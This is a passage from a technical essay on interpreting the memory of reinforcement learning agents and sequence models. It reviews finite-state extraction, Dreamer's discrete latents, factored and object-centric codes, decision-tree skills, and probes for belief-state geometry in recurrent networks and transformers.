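The actions are also continuous, but a Moore machine needs a separate state for each action. Lu and Liu therefore trained a third autoencoder for the actions. With three units, which allow 27 actions, the agent's penalty nearly doubled. Four units, which allow 81, were enough. Inserting the autoencoders for actions and observations made performance 31% worse at first, but further reinforcement learning reduced the drop to about 10%.

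For the memory vector $h$, they added a second term to the training error:

$$L = \lVert h - b(h)\rVert + 10\,\lVert h - b(b(h))\rVert$$

The second term requires the vector to stay accurate after being rounded and rebuilt twice. The network feeds its memory back into itself at every step, so a small reconstruction error can grow over later steps. With all three autoencoders, the agent received about 12% less reward than the original, and its largest distance from the target late in an episode rose by 8%.

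The rounded agent performed fairly well, but its machine was huge. In 400 episodes, or 80,000 steps, it used 16,931 different memory codes and 15,619 observation codes. Minimisation reduced these to 114 states (the paper also gives the figure as 91) and 2,047 groups of observations. Lu and Liu considered it nearly impossible to gain insight from a graph of that size. The recordings also filled at most 80,000 of the 264 million entries in the original table, so the 114 states depend heavily on how minimisation treats the empty entries.

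For readability, the analysis kept only the six states that were visited in at least 17 of 20 test episodes. One is the starting state, in which the platform hardly pushes. In the other five, it pushes as hard as it can in all three directions, with a different combination of signs in each state. In 14 of the 20 episodes, the agent settled into a repeating cycle among these states, and the cycle matched the pattern of the disturbance.

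This gives some insight into how the agent behaves, but it covers only part of what the agent does. An arrow in the six-state graph can stand for many steps through states that the graph leaves out, so the graph can't act as a controller. The 12% loss applies only to the full rounded network, which Lu and Liu acknowledge they still can't fully understand. The task also favours categories more than you would expect from its nine hidden numbers. Because the disturbance is stronger than the thrusters, the best response is often full thrust one way or the other, which is already a nearly discrete choice. In calmer water, where the right thrust would vary smoothly with the disturbance, the same five extreme actions would explain much less.

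### Dimension, randomness or memory?

The number of dimensions in the input or the memory vector poorly predicts whether extraction works. The Pong agent received 6,400-pixel images and its machine needed three states, while the Lunar Lander agent received a short list of measurements and its machine kept more than a thousand.

Randomness has a clearer effect. Researchers could completely simplify the machines extracted from deterministic Atari games, but often could not analyse those from random versions at all, although the images were of the same kind. CartPole and Acrobot also vary between episodes, yet four states are enough for each because the agent can respond to every variation with the same simple rule. Randomness causes trouble when the agent needs to treat episodes differently, or does so anyway. In a deterministic game, a single recording contains everything the agent will ever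 do, so extraction can succeed without showing how the agent would handle other situations.

The number of different pasts that a policy treats differently best explains the results. The arithmetic agents need to distinguish only a few dozen situations, and researchers recovered their rules exactly. Most of the LEXPOP policies perform almost as well with three memory nodes. The policy for avoid-large has to work out which of thousands of environments it is in, and ten nodes are too few to imitate it well. The dimension of the hidden state matters for the same reason. Nine unknown numbers give an agent many more pasts to tell apart, unless limits on its actions make most of the differences irrelevant, as with the underwater platform.

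The evidence for this ranking is indirect because the tasks differ in several ways at once. Lunar Lander is more complex and more random than CartPole, and avoid-large changes the environment as well as the memory the agent needs. A cleaner test would use the underwater platform, add hidden sine waves one at a time, and then repeat the series with disturbances weak enough for the thrusters to cancel. If memory is what matters, the number of states needed to keep a given share of the reward should grow much faster in the second series than in the first.

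## Do many categorical variables used together remove the limit?

The controllers of Hudák and colleagues, which had at most ten memory nodes, could not match a policy that had to identify which of thousands of environments it was in. Instead of using a longer list of nodes, an agent can combine several categorical variables. The number of combinations in this factored code is the product of the variables' sizes. The delivery robot that has to remember which of 20 doors are locked would need about a million values in a single variable. It can record the same facts with 20 two-valued variables, and a network needs only 40 outputs to give a probability for every value.

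A factored code also makes better use of experience. With 160,000 categories for four hidden numbers, a million steps gave an average of about six visits to each category. Four variables with 20 values each cover the same grid, and each value gets 50,000 visits on average. A drone can then learn about heavy payloads from every flight that carries one, whatever the wind, as long as the payload's effect doesn't depend too much on the wind.

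Koul and colleagues' 64-unit bottlenecks were already factored codes, but the researchers numbered each combination of unit values as a single state. Other agents keep the variables separate and use them to predict what happens next.

### The two parts of Dreamer's memory

The best-known agents of this kind belong to the Dreamer series. They learn a world model, a simulator built from past experience, and train their policy inside it. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020) introduced the second version, DreamerV2, which has 32 categorical variables with 32 values each. These allow $32^{32}$, or about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸, combinations. In one-hot form, each combination is a list of 1,024 numbers, of which 32 are 1 and the rest are 0.

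The categories are only one part of the model's memory. The core of the world model, the recurrent state-space model, has three rules:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t), \qquad \hat z_t \sim p(\hat z_t \mid h_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the current image, $a_t$ the action, $z_t$ the 32 categorical variables and $h_t$ a memory vector of real numbers. At each step, the model updates $h_t$ from the previous step and uses the image to sample $z_t$. It also learns to predict the categories without the image, which gives $\hat z_t$. These predictions let it simulate future steps without new images, and DreamerV2 trains its policy on imagined sequences of 15 steps. During training on one game, the policy learned from 468 billion imagined states, compared with 50 million inputs from the game.

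The policy receives both $h_t$ and the categories. *TransDreamer* (2022) describes the recurrent part as modelling how things depend on each other over time, and the sampled part as capturing randomness in the world. Suppose a Dreamer agent plays a version of Heaven/Hell with images. Between the signpost and the junction, it sees the same images in both worlds, but $h_t$ can store which world it is in. Training doesn't force $z_t$ to repeat this information, because the policy gets $h_t$ anyway. Someone who recorded only the categories at each step might therefore find the same codes in both worlds and be unable to explain the turn at the junction.

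The full sequence of past categories and actions determines $h_t$, given its starting value. But a reader would have to run the network $f$ to compute $h_t$ from that sequence, and $f$ is the part that needs explaining.

DreamerV3 keeps this design. *Augmenting Replay in World Models for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2024) follows its layout of 32 variables with 32 classes each, joined to a recurrent vector, and *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) describes the same two parts. *Mastering Diverse Control Tasks through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues) reports that DreamerV3 outperforms specialised methods on more than 150 tasks with a single configuration. Its successor, Dreamer 4, has a new objective and architecture (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*), so this description may not apply to it.

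### Why discrete codes might help an agent learn

The first Dreamer used normally distributed latent variables. Hafner and colleagues tested the switch to categorical ones by training DreamerV2 with each type on 55 Atari games. The categorical version scored higher on 42 games and lower on 8, and the two scored within 5% of each other on the remaining 5. The average score, as a share of the human world record capped at 1 for each game, was 0.25 with categorical variables and 0.19 with normally distributed ones. DreamerV2 also trains the guess $\hat z_t$ towards $z_t$ faster than it trains $z_t$ towards the guess. When the researchers removed this difference in speed, the average fell from 0.25 to 0.16.

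They write that they don't know why categories help, and they offer four hypotheses:

- A categorical distribution can give separate probabilities to several quite different outcomes, which a single bell curve has to blur together.
- The code is sparse, which may help the agent generalise.
- The straight-through gradient leaves out a factor that might otherwise make gradients explode or vanish.
- Atari games are full of sudden changes, such as entering a new room, and categories may suit these better than continuous numbers do.

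The first hypothesis is exact only for a single variable. Given $h_t$, the model samples the 32 variables independently. If two of them should always agree, and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability, their samples will disagree half the time.

Meyer, White and Machado (2023), in *Harnessing Discrete Representations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the cause in much smaller environments. Their agent moves through a grid, which in some versions has a wall with a gap or a locked door that needs a key. They recorded a million random moves, trained one autoencoder with a discrete code and others with continuous codes, and then trained a world model on each code. They ran the same policy for 30 steps in the real grid and in each model, and measured how far each model's distribution of states was from the real one.

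All the models did equally well in an empty grid. In the harder grids, the discrete model was more accurate, mainly because the continuous ones rarely predicted uncommon events such as picking up the key. But this advantage disappeared when Meyer and colleagues made the world models larger. It seems continuous codes can support the same predictions but need a bigger network.

They then represented the same discrete code both as one-hot lists and as the learned vectors that the categories stand for. Both versions contain the same information, but the one-hot version was far more accurate. Meyer and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from sparse, binary inputs rather than from discreteness itself, although they didn't test sparsity and binary values separately.

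Another experiment tested how quickly agents adapt when the layout changes every 40,000 or 100,000 steps. The table shows the average reward per layout.

| Code | Grid with a gap in the wall | Grid with key and door |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from reward alone | 28 | 14 |
| Continuous | 382 | 866 |
| Continuous but sparse | 574 | 1,033 |
| Discrete, one-hot | 674 | 1,324 |

The sparse continuous code achieves more than half of the discrete code's improvement over the continuous one in the first grid and over a third in the second, which again suggests that sparsity matters. These results exclude the time the agents needed to learn their codes. When the policy and the code started learning at the same time, in a grid that never changed, the discrete autoencoder was the slowest of the three. Grids are also discrete, so they may favour discrete codes.

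### Codes with an order

Robot control is a harder test because positions and speeds are continuous. Scannell, Nakhaei and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete Codebook World Models for Continuous Control*, built a world model whose code has 512 variables with 15 values each, or about 10⁶⁰² combinations. Unlike Dreamer's categories, these values have an order. For each variable, an encoder produces two real numbers, and the model rounds each of them with

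$$\text{round}\left(\left\lfloor \tfrac{L}{2} \right\rfloor \tanh(x)\right)$$

where $L$ is the number of levels. With $L = 5$ for the first number and $L = 3$ for the second, and after rescaling to the range from −1 to 1, the 15 codes form a grid of five columns and three rows. Neighbouring codes in a row are 0.5 apart, while opposite corners are about 2.8 apart. With one-hot codes, every pair is $\sqrt 2$ apart. With ordered levels, the network can treat neighbouring values, such as similar payloads, alike from the start.

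Strictly speaking, these codes are quantised continuous numbers rather than categorical latents. Their order can also help a reader, who can plot the levels along an axis and check whether higher levels go with heavier payloads. With unordered categories, the reader has to look up the meaning of each value separately.

Scannell and colleagues compared several versions of their model on ten simulated control tasks and ten manipulation tasks. They varied whether the code was discrete or continuous, whether training used classification or regression, and whether the model predicted a single next code or a probability for each possible one. Agents with discrete codes learned from less experience than those with continuous codes. The best version combined a discrete code, classification and random sampling of the next code during training. Classification without sampling gave no such improvement,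 so they attribute the gain to the sampling. Adding randomness to continuous codes sometimes helped on the control tasks but made performance much worse on the manipulation tasks.

They also fed one-hot codes to the parts of the agent that predict reward, estimate value and choose actions. The agent learned as efficiently as with ordered codes on every task except one with a walking humanoid, though each training step took longer. When they changed the encoding in the part that predicts the next code as well, the agent failed to learn. Meyer and colleagues, by contrast, had found that one-hot codes worked much better than vectors. A plausible reason is that their vectors had no built-in order and their grids had few continuous quantities for an order to represent, but the two studies also trained their models differently.

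Across 80 tasks, with three training runs each, the complete agent generally matched TD-MPC2, a strong agent with a continuous code, and beat DreamerV3. The comparison with DreamerV3 is weak evidence about codes, because Scannell and colleagues attribute DreamerV3's poor results on the harder tasks to its training on reconstructing observations. They tested the code more directly by putting their discrete code into TD-MPC2, which improved TD-MPC2's performance.

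Two features of this agent limit what its codes could explain. When it plans, it averages the possible next codes, weighted by their probabilities, and the average usually lies between the 15 permitted values. The agent therefore represents the present observation with discrete categories, but usually not the imagined future on which it bases its choice. The tasks are also fully observed, so the agent has no recurrent memory and no hidden state to estimate. The results support using discrete codes for learning but don't show how well they represent hidden states.

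### Reading the variables one at a time

A graph with a node for each of the 10⁴⁸ possible combinations would be too large to draw. An agent visits only a tiny fraction of them, but if even 1% of DreamerV2's 50 million inputs from a game produced a new combination, the graph would still have half a million nodes. Drawing a small graph for each variable is more promising. DreamerV2 would need 32 graphs with 32 nodes each, which a person could read with some patience.

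Separate graphs are accurate only if each variable changes independently of the others. Suppose that a code has $d$ variables with $K$ values each, and that the next value of each depends on its own present value and on $p$ other variables. For each action, a complete description of the changes then has to cover

$$d\,K^{\,p+1}$$

cases. The table compares the robot's 20 doors with a code of Dreamer's size.

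| Other variables that affect each one ($p$) | 20 variables, 2 values each | 32 variables, 32 values each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 80 | 32,768 |
| 2 | 160 | about 1 million |
| 5 | 1,280 | about 34 billion |
| All | about 21 million | about 5 × 10⁴⁹ |

In Dreamer, the memory vector $h_t$ depends on all the variables of the previous step, and the next value of every variable depends on $h_t$. This structure allows the worst case in the last row, with the rest of $h_t$ as a further influence. Training might make most of these links too weak to matter, but someone would have to measure that.

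The variables also need meanings. One variable could record whether door 1 is locked, and another whether doors 1 and 2 are both locked or both unlocked. Together they hold the same information as one variable per door, but unlocking door 1 changes both of them. This is a discrete version of the ambiguity in learned coordinates, and good predictions don't rule it out. The DreamerV2 comparisons measure game scores, which don't show what any one variable stands for. A researcher could test this with DreamerV2's image predictor by changing one variable, keeping $h_t$ and the other 31 fixed, and checking what moves in the predicted image. The variable can be given a name if the same object always moves in the same way, but not if the effect depends on the values of the other variables.

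The model may also have no variable for what matters most in a game. DreamerV2 did worse than other agents on Video Pinball, and Hafner and colleagues suspect that the model never learned to represent the ball, because it occupies a single pixel and hardly affects the error in the predicted image.

Factoring therefore makes an explanation readable again when there are few factors, a person can name each one, and each changes nearly independently of the rest. The robot's doors would meet these conditions if different people locked them independently. Even then, the robot's route might depend on all 20 doors at once, so the graphs would explain what it remembers better than why it turns left.

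When states are hidden, factors that change independently can still become linked in the agent's belief. Suppose two doors each have an independent 10% chance of having been forced, and an alarm sounds if at least one has. After the alarm, the probability for each door rises to 53%. An agent that stores only these two numbers and treats the doors as independent would assign a 22% chance to neither having been forced, which the alarm rules out, and a 28% chance to both having been forced, when the correct figure is 5%. To keep the belief correct, the agent has to store the link as well, and a reader has to know about it.

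### Factors with names

One way to get factors that people can name is to choose them beforehand. In *Object-Centric World Models from Few-Shot Annotations for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Jelley and colleagues, 2025), a person marks the important objects in typically 6 to 12 frames of a game. In Pong, these are the two paddles and the ball. An existing image model then tracks the objects, and the world model gives each one its own code of 16 variables with 16 values each. Another code, of 32 variables with 32 values each, represents the whole scene.

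On 26 Atari games with little training, adding object codes to a world model raised the average score from 114% to 135% of human performance. The median rose only from 42.5% to 43.8%. Nearly all of the gain came from the 13 games in which the tracker could find every relevant object.

Someone studying such an agent knows which variables belong to the ball. But the ball's code alone has about 2 × 10¹⁹ combinations, and its variables have no names. The objects and the scene can also influence each other at every step of the world model, and its predictors receive continuous vectors. The scores show that the grouping helps the agent learn, but they don't measure whether a person can follow its reasoning.

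Da Costa, Ansari and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Building Blocks for Structured World Models*, want to build the whole model from readable parts. For discrete processes they propose hidden Markov models, which are POMDPs without actions or rewards, and for continuous ones they propose systems that switch between simple linear rules. The parts can combine in several ways:

- Factorisation gives separate variables to things that vary independently, such as an object's position and colour.
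- Hierarchy lets a slow, abstract level set the starting point for a faster, more detailed one.
- Further variables can record how a quantity is changing, such as its velocity, and so provide memory.

Sparse connections between the variables keep the model near the top of the table above. Hierarchy helps because a person can read the abstract level first and look at the details only where needed. Ten variables can be connected in more than 10¹² possible patterns, so Da Costa and colleagues fix most of the pattern in advance and search only over the number of levels, factors and steps of memory.

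Da Costa and colleagues draw their evidence mostly from earlier work, some of it their own. The strongest example is a model of this family that learned Atari-style games about as well as DreamerV3, with far fewer parameters and faster early progress. In the studies of robots and behaviour that they cite, researchers wrote the structure by hand. Da Costa and colleagues acknowledge that learning structure and parameters together at scale is still unsolved, and that hidden Markov models scale poorly to many dimensions. So a model can have readable factors when someone already knows what they should be, but learning them from data works only for fairly small problems.

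### Discrete skills for continuous movements

Categories can also explain part of an agent's behaviour and leave the rest to a network. *SkillTree* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to simulated robot arms that carry out several household or office tasks in a row. In the kitchen tasks, the agent receives 60 numbers at each step and outputs nine, too many for a readable table of actions.

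Wen and colleagues first cut recorded movements into ten-step segments and train a network to assign each segment to one of 16 skills, or eight in one environment. A second network turns a skill and the current observation into continuous movements. Every ten steps, a decision tree chooses the next skill through a series of yes-or-no tests on the observation, such as whether a joint has passed a certain angle. Training requires a tree that gives probabilities at each branch, so they then train an ordinary tree to imitate it.

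The table gives the average number of subtasks completed. The neural policy chooses from continuous skills, and the large trees are ordinary decision trees that imitate that policy.

| Environment | Neural policy | Large tree, about 1,000 leaves | SkillTree, 64 leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, first sequence | 3.08 | 2.11 | 3.06 |
| Kitchen, second sequence | 2.82 | 1.16 | 2.52 |
| Drawer, slider and lights | 2.80 | 1.02 | 2.42 |
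| Office cleaning | 1.48 | 0.00 | 2.00 |

When Wen and colleagues trained the final tree only on the more successful episodes, its results rose to 3.25, 2.62 and 3.00 in the first three environments and stayed at 2.00 in the office. A tree with only three levels, and at most eight leaves, still completed 3.03 subtasks in the first kitchen sequence. To find out what each skill does, the researchers made the robot use a single skill throughout an episode and recorded which subtasks it completed. Different skills favoured different subtasks, but some completed several, so a short name such as "move the kettle" would not fit every skill.

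The tree shows when the robot changes what it is doing. The second network determines how the arm moves during those ten steps, and a failure there, such as a slipping grip, would not appear in the tree. Wen and colleagues note that the tree isn't suited to images and that their method needs a set of recorded movements to learn from. The tree also has no memory. It uses the positions of the arm and the objects, all of which the robot observes, so a robot that had to remember whether it had already switched on a burner behind a closed door would need that fact as an additional input.

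## Can continuous memory be explained without cutting it into categories?

The best policy for Tiger with a growl of varying loudness has no exact finite graph, yet a few lines of text describe it completely. The log-odds $\ell$ that the tiger is on the left start at 0, and each growl $x$ changes them to

$$\ell' = \ell + 2.07x$$

The agent opens the right door if the result is above a threshold $c$, opens the left door if it is below $-c$, and otherwise listens again.

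A log-odds threshold of 4 corresponds to a belief of 0.982. Growls of 1.5, 0.2, −0.3 and 0.9 take the log-odds to 3.11, 3.52, 2.90 and 4.76, which pass the threshold only at the fourth growl, so the agent listens four times and then opens the right door. A reader can repeat the calculation for any other series of growls, including unrecorded ones.

This explanation consists of an axis with a known meaning, a rule for moving along it, and a readout that turns the position on the axis into an action. The same parts can describe a faulty agent. Suppose training produced an agent that loses a tenth of its log-odds at every step. Its rule is $\ell' = 0.9\ell + 2.07x$, which differs from the correct rule only in that $\ell$ is multiplied by 0.9 instead of 1. If this agent hears a long series of faint growls, each 0.19, its log-odds approach 3.93 and never reach the 4 needed to open a door, so it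 listens forever. An agent with the correct rule would open a door after the eleventh growl.

A trained agent's memory vector has no labelled axes, so to explain it this way, a researcher has to find a direction that corresponds to the log-odds, work out how observations move the memory along it, and check that the agent's actions depend on it. Several hidden quantities would require several directions, but the number of directions grows much more slowly than the number of categories. Four hidden numbers that took 160,000 cells need four directions if the agent keeps only a best estimate of each, or 14 if it keeps a full normal distribution over all four.

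### How much of the belief is in the memory vector?

The shared information that Lambrechts measured in reward-trained networks is the most direct evidence from reinforcement learning. Its formal name is mutual information, and for a memory vector $h$ and a belief $b$ it is

$$I(h;b) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{p(h,b)}{p(h)\,p(b)}\right]$$

Mutual information is zero if the memory vector and the belief are independent. One bit is enough to distinguish between two equally likely beliefs. Nobody can directly compute the probabilities that define mutual information for a trained network, so Lambrechts trained a second network to distinguish vectors and beliefs from the same moment from mismatched pairs. How well this network does so gives a lower bound on the mutual information.

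The T-Maze task resembles Heaven/Hell, with a long corridor between the clue at the start and the junction. With a corridor of length 50 and reliable movement, the belief always assigns probability 1 to one of 102 states (51 positions in each of two layouts). The mutual information therefore can't exceed $\log_2 102$, or 6.67 bits. The best agents reached about 6.5 bits, and no agent with less than 5 bits earned the maximum reward.

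The hidden state in Mountain Hike is continuous. The agent moves across a landscape and observes only a noisy measurement of its altitude, which also determines its reward. The exact belief has no formula here, so Lambrechts approximated it with a particle filter and fed the particles to the second network. In a harder version, the agent also doesn't know which of four directions it is facing. The table shows how closely reward and mutual information correlated across five types of recurrent network.

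| Task | Linear correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| T-Maze, corridor of 50 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| T-Maze, corridor of 100 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| T-Maze, corridor of 50, 30% random moves | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Mountain Hike | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Mountain Hike, unknown direction | 0.60 | 0.62 |

Reward and mutual information both rise during training, so they would be somewhat correlated even if neither depended on the other. But in T-Maze, the types of network that earned more reward at a given stage of training also tended to have more information about the belief.

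To test whether agents drop information they don't need, Lambrechts added hidden quantities that drifted at random and had no effect on the reward. Information about these quantities in the agents' memory kept falling long after the agents had found the best policy, but it did not disappear. With four irrelevant quantities in T-Maze, the memory vector still shared more information with them than with the relevant part of the belief. Such a memory therefore contains many things that have no bearing on what the agent does.

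Mutual information measures how much of the belief is in the memory, but not which part or in what form. In T-Maze, an agent that always knew its position but had forgotten the layout would turn the wrong way half the time, yet it could have up to 5.67 bits of mutual information, more than the 5 bits that every fully successful agent had. The measure also stays the same under any reversible recoding, so an encrypted copy of the log-odds has as much mutual information with the belief as a plain copy. A high value therefore indicates that the memory contains information about the belief, but doesn't identify an axis that encodes it.

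### Linear probes

A linear probe looks for such an axis. It predicts the belief from the memory vector with the formula

$$\hat b = Wh + k$$

where the researcher chooses the matrix $W$ and the constants $k$ to make the squared error as small as possible on one set of recordings, then tests them on another. Each row of $W$ is a direction in the memory vector. The usual score, $R^2$, is the share of the variation in the belief that the probe accounts for. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the average.

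A more flexible probe would usually score higher, but the probe itself might compute the belief from a raw record of the observations. Even a linear probe can do some of this computation. In Tiger with loudness, the log-odds are a weighted sum of the growls, so a linear probe would recover them from a memory that only stored each growl separately.

An untrained network is a useful comparison. Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, trained recurrent networks of 50 units on a simulated version of a task for mice, in which a reward follows an odour after 1.2 to 2.8 seconds. In one version, 10% of trials have no reward, so the odour doesn't guarantee one. The networks took no actions but learned to estimate future reward by temporal-difference learning, a reinforcement learning method that corrects each estimate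 using the next reward and the next estimate.

Linear probes for the belief over 25 possible states reached an $R^2$ of 0.61 in the version where every trial had a reward and 0.67 in the other version. Before the networks were trained, the probes already reached 0.38 and 0.41, because even a random recurrent network retains traces of recent observations. Only the rise of about 0.25 is therefore evidence of learning, but it is still notable because the networks were trained to output only one number.

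But Hennig and colleagues also found that smaller networks could estimate future reward just as well, even though their memory resembled the belief less. So even when a network performs well, a probe for beliefs may not find the quantities it uses.

### Belief geometry in networks that predict

Researchers have found closer matches in transformers, the type of network used in current language models. At each position in a sequence, a transformer computes a list of numbers, its activations, from everything up to that position. It does not pass a memory vector from step to step.

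Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained a transformer to predict the next symbol of a process called Mess3. The process has three hidden states and produces three symbols. If $T^{(x)}$ contains the probabilities of producing symbol $x$ while moving from one hidden state to another, an observer's belief changes by

$$b' = \frac{b\,T^{(x)}}{b\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

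which is Bayes' rule without actions. The column of ones, $\mathbf{1}$, adds up the entries so that the new probabilities sum to 1.

Each belief is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about a different hidden state. The arrangement of all possible beliefs is called the belief geometry of the process. For Mess3, this geometry is a fractal with finer structure at every scale, so no finite graph could have a node for each belief. But each belief can be described with two coordinates, and three update formulas, one for each symbol, generate the whole pattern.

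Shai and colleagues found this fractal on a plane in the transformer's 64-dimensional activation space. A probe fitted to 20% of the data reproduced the pattern on the other 80%. When the researchers paired the activations with the wrong beliefs, the probe placed every point near the centre of the triangle, so the pattern was not just an artifact of fitting the probe.

A probe of this kind locates the belief but doesn't show how the network updates it. Bayes' rule updates a belief one symbol at a time, whereas attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions, processes all earlier symbols at once. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) examined single-layer transformers trained to predict Mess3. They found that each symbol contributes an arrow pointing towards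 one corner of the triangle. Attention adds these arrows, giving less weight to older symbols. In their main example, the weight is multiplied by 0.55 with each step back.

The sum is only an approximation because it treats each symbol as separate evidence, while the exact effect of a symbol depends on the belief at the time. The activations at this stage form a different fractal, and the rest of the layer, a small ordinary network, turns it into the correct one. Tiger with loudness wouldn't need this correction or the fading weights, because the tiger doesn't move and the log-odds of separate growls add up exactly.

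### Does the probe find a belief or just the next prediction?

A network trained to predict the next symbol might store only each symbol's probability of coming next. For Mess3, a linear probe can't distinguish these probabilities from the belief over hidden states, because each is a linear function of the other.

Different beliefs can give the same prediction of the next digit. Shai and colleagues show this with another process, which repeats a 0, a 1 and a random digit. An observer who has seen nothing yet expects 0 or 1 with equal probability. An observer who knows that the random digit is next has the same expectation, but also knows that a 0 will follow it. A network that stored only the next probabilities would lose this difference. To test for such a loss, Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on a third process, which has 36 possible beliefs, many with the same next prediction.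 They decoded beliefs from the transformer's activations, and the distances between them matched the distances between the true beliefs with an $R^2$ of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between the next predictions. They had to combine the activations of all layers to find this match.

In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied the same control to six general-purpose language models not trained on such processes. They gave each language model sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models and probed the last 5,000 positions, where predictions had stopped improving. The best layer reached an average $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the process and the language model.

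They then calculated how well a linear probe could recover the belief from the exact next-letter probabilities alone. In two of the four families of processes, probes on the activations beat this limit. In a third, they did so for about half of the settings in most models. In the fourth, Mess3, no difference is possible. High scores still call for some caution, because in three families the probes also did surprisingly well on sequences without long-range structure.

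Balcells and colleagues also changed the activations to match a different belief. The models' predictions moved towards those the new belief implies, but didn't when the researchers inserted an unrelated belief. This is evidence that the models use the information. However, the belief includes the next-letter probabilities, so the effect could come from that part alone. The researchers leave open whether the rest of the belief influences later predictions.

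### Larger hidden states

Poker has a hidden state of more realistic size. Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Beliefs*, trained a GPT-2-sized model to fill in missing parts of more than two million simulated six-player games. A linear probe identified the rank of a player's hand, such as a pair, about 80% of the time, and a two-layer probe about 98% of the time. But the rank follows from cards in the record, so this doesn't test what the model infers about hidden cards. The two-layer probe might also compute part of the rank from the cards instead of reading it from the model.

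In the other test, Kamel and colleagues hid the opponents' cards and trained a two-layer probe to predict the player's chance of winning. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.59 with simulated estimates, accounting for about 35% of the variation. Before any shared cards appear, there are about 10¹⁵ ways to deal two cards to each of five opponents. The chance of winning reduces a belief over all of these deals to one number, so the result does not come close to recovering the belief.

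A belief about many things can be simpler if its parts are independent. In *Beliefs in Feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to predict simulated agents that respond to one another. They proved that if an observer's beliefs about the agents start out independent and the observer sees everything the agents do, the beliefs stay independent. A network can then store one belief per agent. In their main test, each agent has nine combinations of internal state and latest action, so a joint belief about five agents needs 59,048 numbers, while five separate beliefs need 40 in total.

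The trained networks represented a separate belief about each agent, which takes fewer dimensions than a joint belief about all of them. Ehrlich and colleagues counted principal components, which are directions in the activations ordered by how much the activations vary along them. For three to five agents, the number of components needed to cover 95% of the variation was within one of the number expected for separate beliefs. With five agents, joint beliefs would have needed 124 components, about 11 times as many. In a test with two agents, replacing the belief about one of them shifted the predictions about 98% of the way to those that Bayes' rule gives for the new belief.

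The belief needs more dimensions when the observer misses some of what happens. When Ehrlich and colleagues removed one agent's actions from the data for another pair of agents, the exact belief grew from 8 dimensions to about 22. The networks needed 27 components on average, compared with 16 with the full data. As with the two doors and the alarm, a shared piece of evidence linked beliefs that had been independent. Agents in reinforcement learning often see only part of what others do, so they can't always keep one simple belief per agent.

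### Reward and prediction

These networks had different training goals, which affects how far the results apply to reinforcement learning agents.

| Study | What the network learned to do | Trained by reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Lambrechts | Estimate the value of actions and choose among them | Yes |
| Hennig and colleagues | Estimate future reward, without choosing actions | Yes |
| Shai and colleagues, Piotrowski and colleagues | Predict the next symbol | No |
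| Balcells and colleagues | Predict text, before the researchers obtained the models | No |
| Kamel and colleagues | Fill in gaps in poker records | No |
| Ehrlich and colleagues | Predict the behaviour of interacting agents | No |

A network that predicts symbols benefits from every distinction that affects future symbols, while an agent trained by reward benefits only from distinctions that affect its reward. The agent may even learn a rule that ignores some distinctions that matter to its reward, as Nishimori and colleagues' Tiger agent did. The near-perfect fractals in transformers therefore don't show that a reward-trained agent stores an equally complete belief. They are more relevant to agents like Dreamer, whose world model also trains its memory to predict images.

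### Finding the rule of motion

Fixed-point analysis can show how a recurrent network's memory changes. *Opening the Black Box* (Sussillo and Barak, 2012) describes the network by the equation $\dot x = F(x)$, where $x$ is the list of activations and $F(x)$ is their rate of change when the input is constant. The method has three steps.

1. Define $q(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}|F(x)|^2$, which is half the squared speed of the activations.
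2. Start from many points that the network passes through in normal use, and adjust each one until $q$ is as small as possible. If $q$ reaches zero, the point is a fixed point. If it stops slightly above zero, the point is a slow point, where the activations barely change.
3. Near each of these points, replace $F$ with a linear approximation. This separates the motion into independent directions and shows whether a small displacement along each one shrinks or grows.

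If all displacements shrink, the point is an attractor, and nearby activations settle there. If they shrink in most directions but grow in one, the point is a saddle, and activations on opposite sides of it move towards different attractors.

Sussillo and Barak used supervised learning to train a network of 1,000 units to remember whether the latest pulse on each of three inputs was positive or negative. They found 26 fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each combination of three remembered signs, and most of the others were saddles between them. When the researchers gradually strengthened a pulse from zero, the activations came closer to a saddle before switching to the new attractor. The saddle thus marks how strong a pulse has to be to change the memory.

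This network can be drawn as a graph, with the attractors as nodes and the 24 possible changes of one sign as arrows. Koul and colleagues obtained the same kind of graph by rounding, but here the categories come from the network's own dynamics. Fixed-point analysis can therefore indicate whether a continuous memory is naturally discrete before anyone divides it into states.

When a memory stores a continuous quantity, its fixed points can instead form a continuous line. In Tiger with loudness, for example, the correct rule leaves every value of the log-odds unchanged when the agent hears silence ($x = 0$), so every value is a fixed point. A trained network may only approximate this line, with activations that drift slowly along it, so slow points matter too.

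Sussillo and Barak also trained a network of 200 units to produce sine waves at 51 frequencies, each selected by a constant input. For each input, they found a fixed point in the middle of the loop the activations traced. The linear approximation at that point rotated at almost exactly the output's frequency. A similar analysis might help explain Lu and Liu's underwater platform, whose agent had to anticipate pushes that followed sine waves. But that agent's observations changed as the platform moved, so a researcher would have to decide which input to hold constant.

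### Phase portraits and their limits

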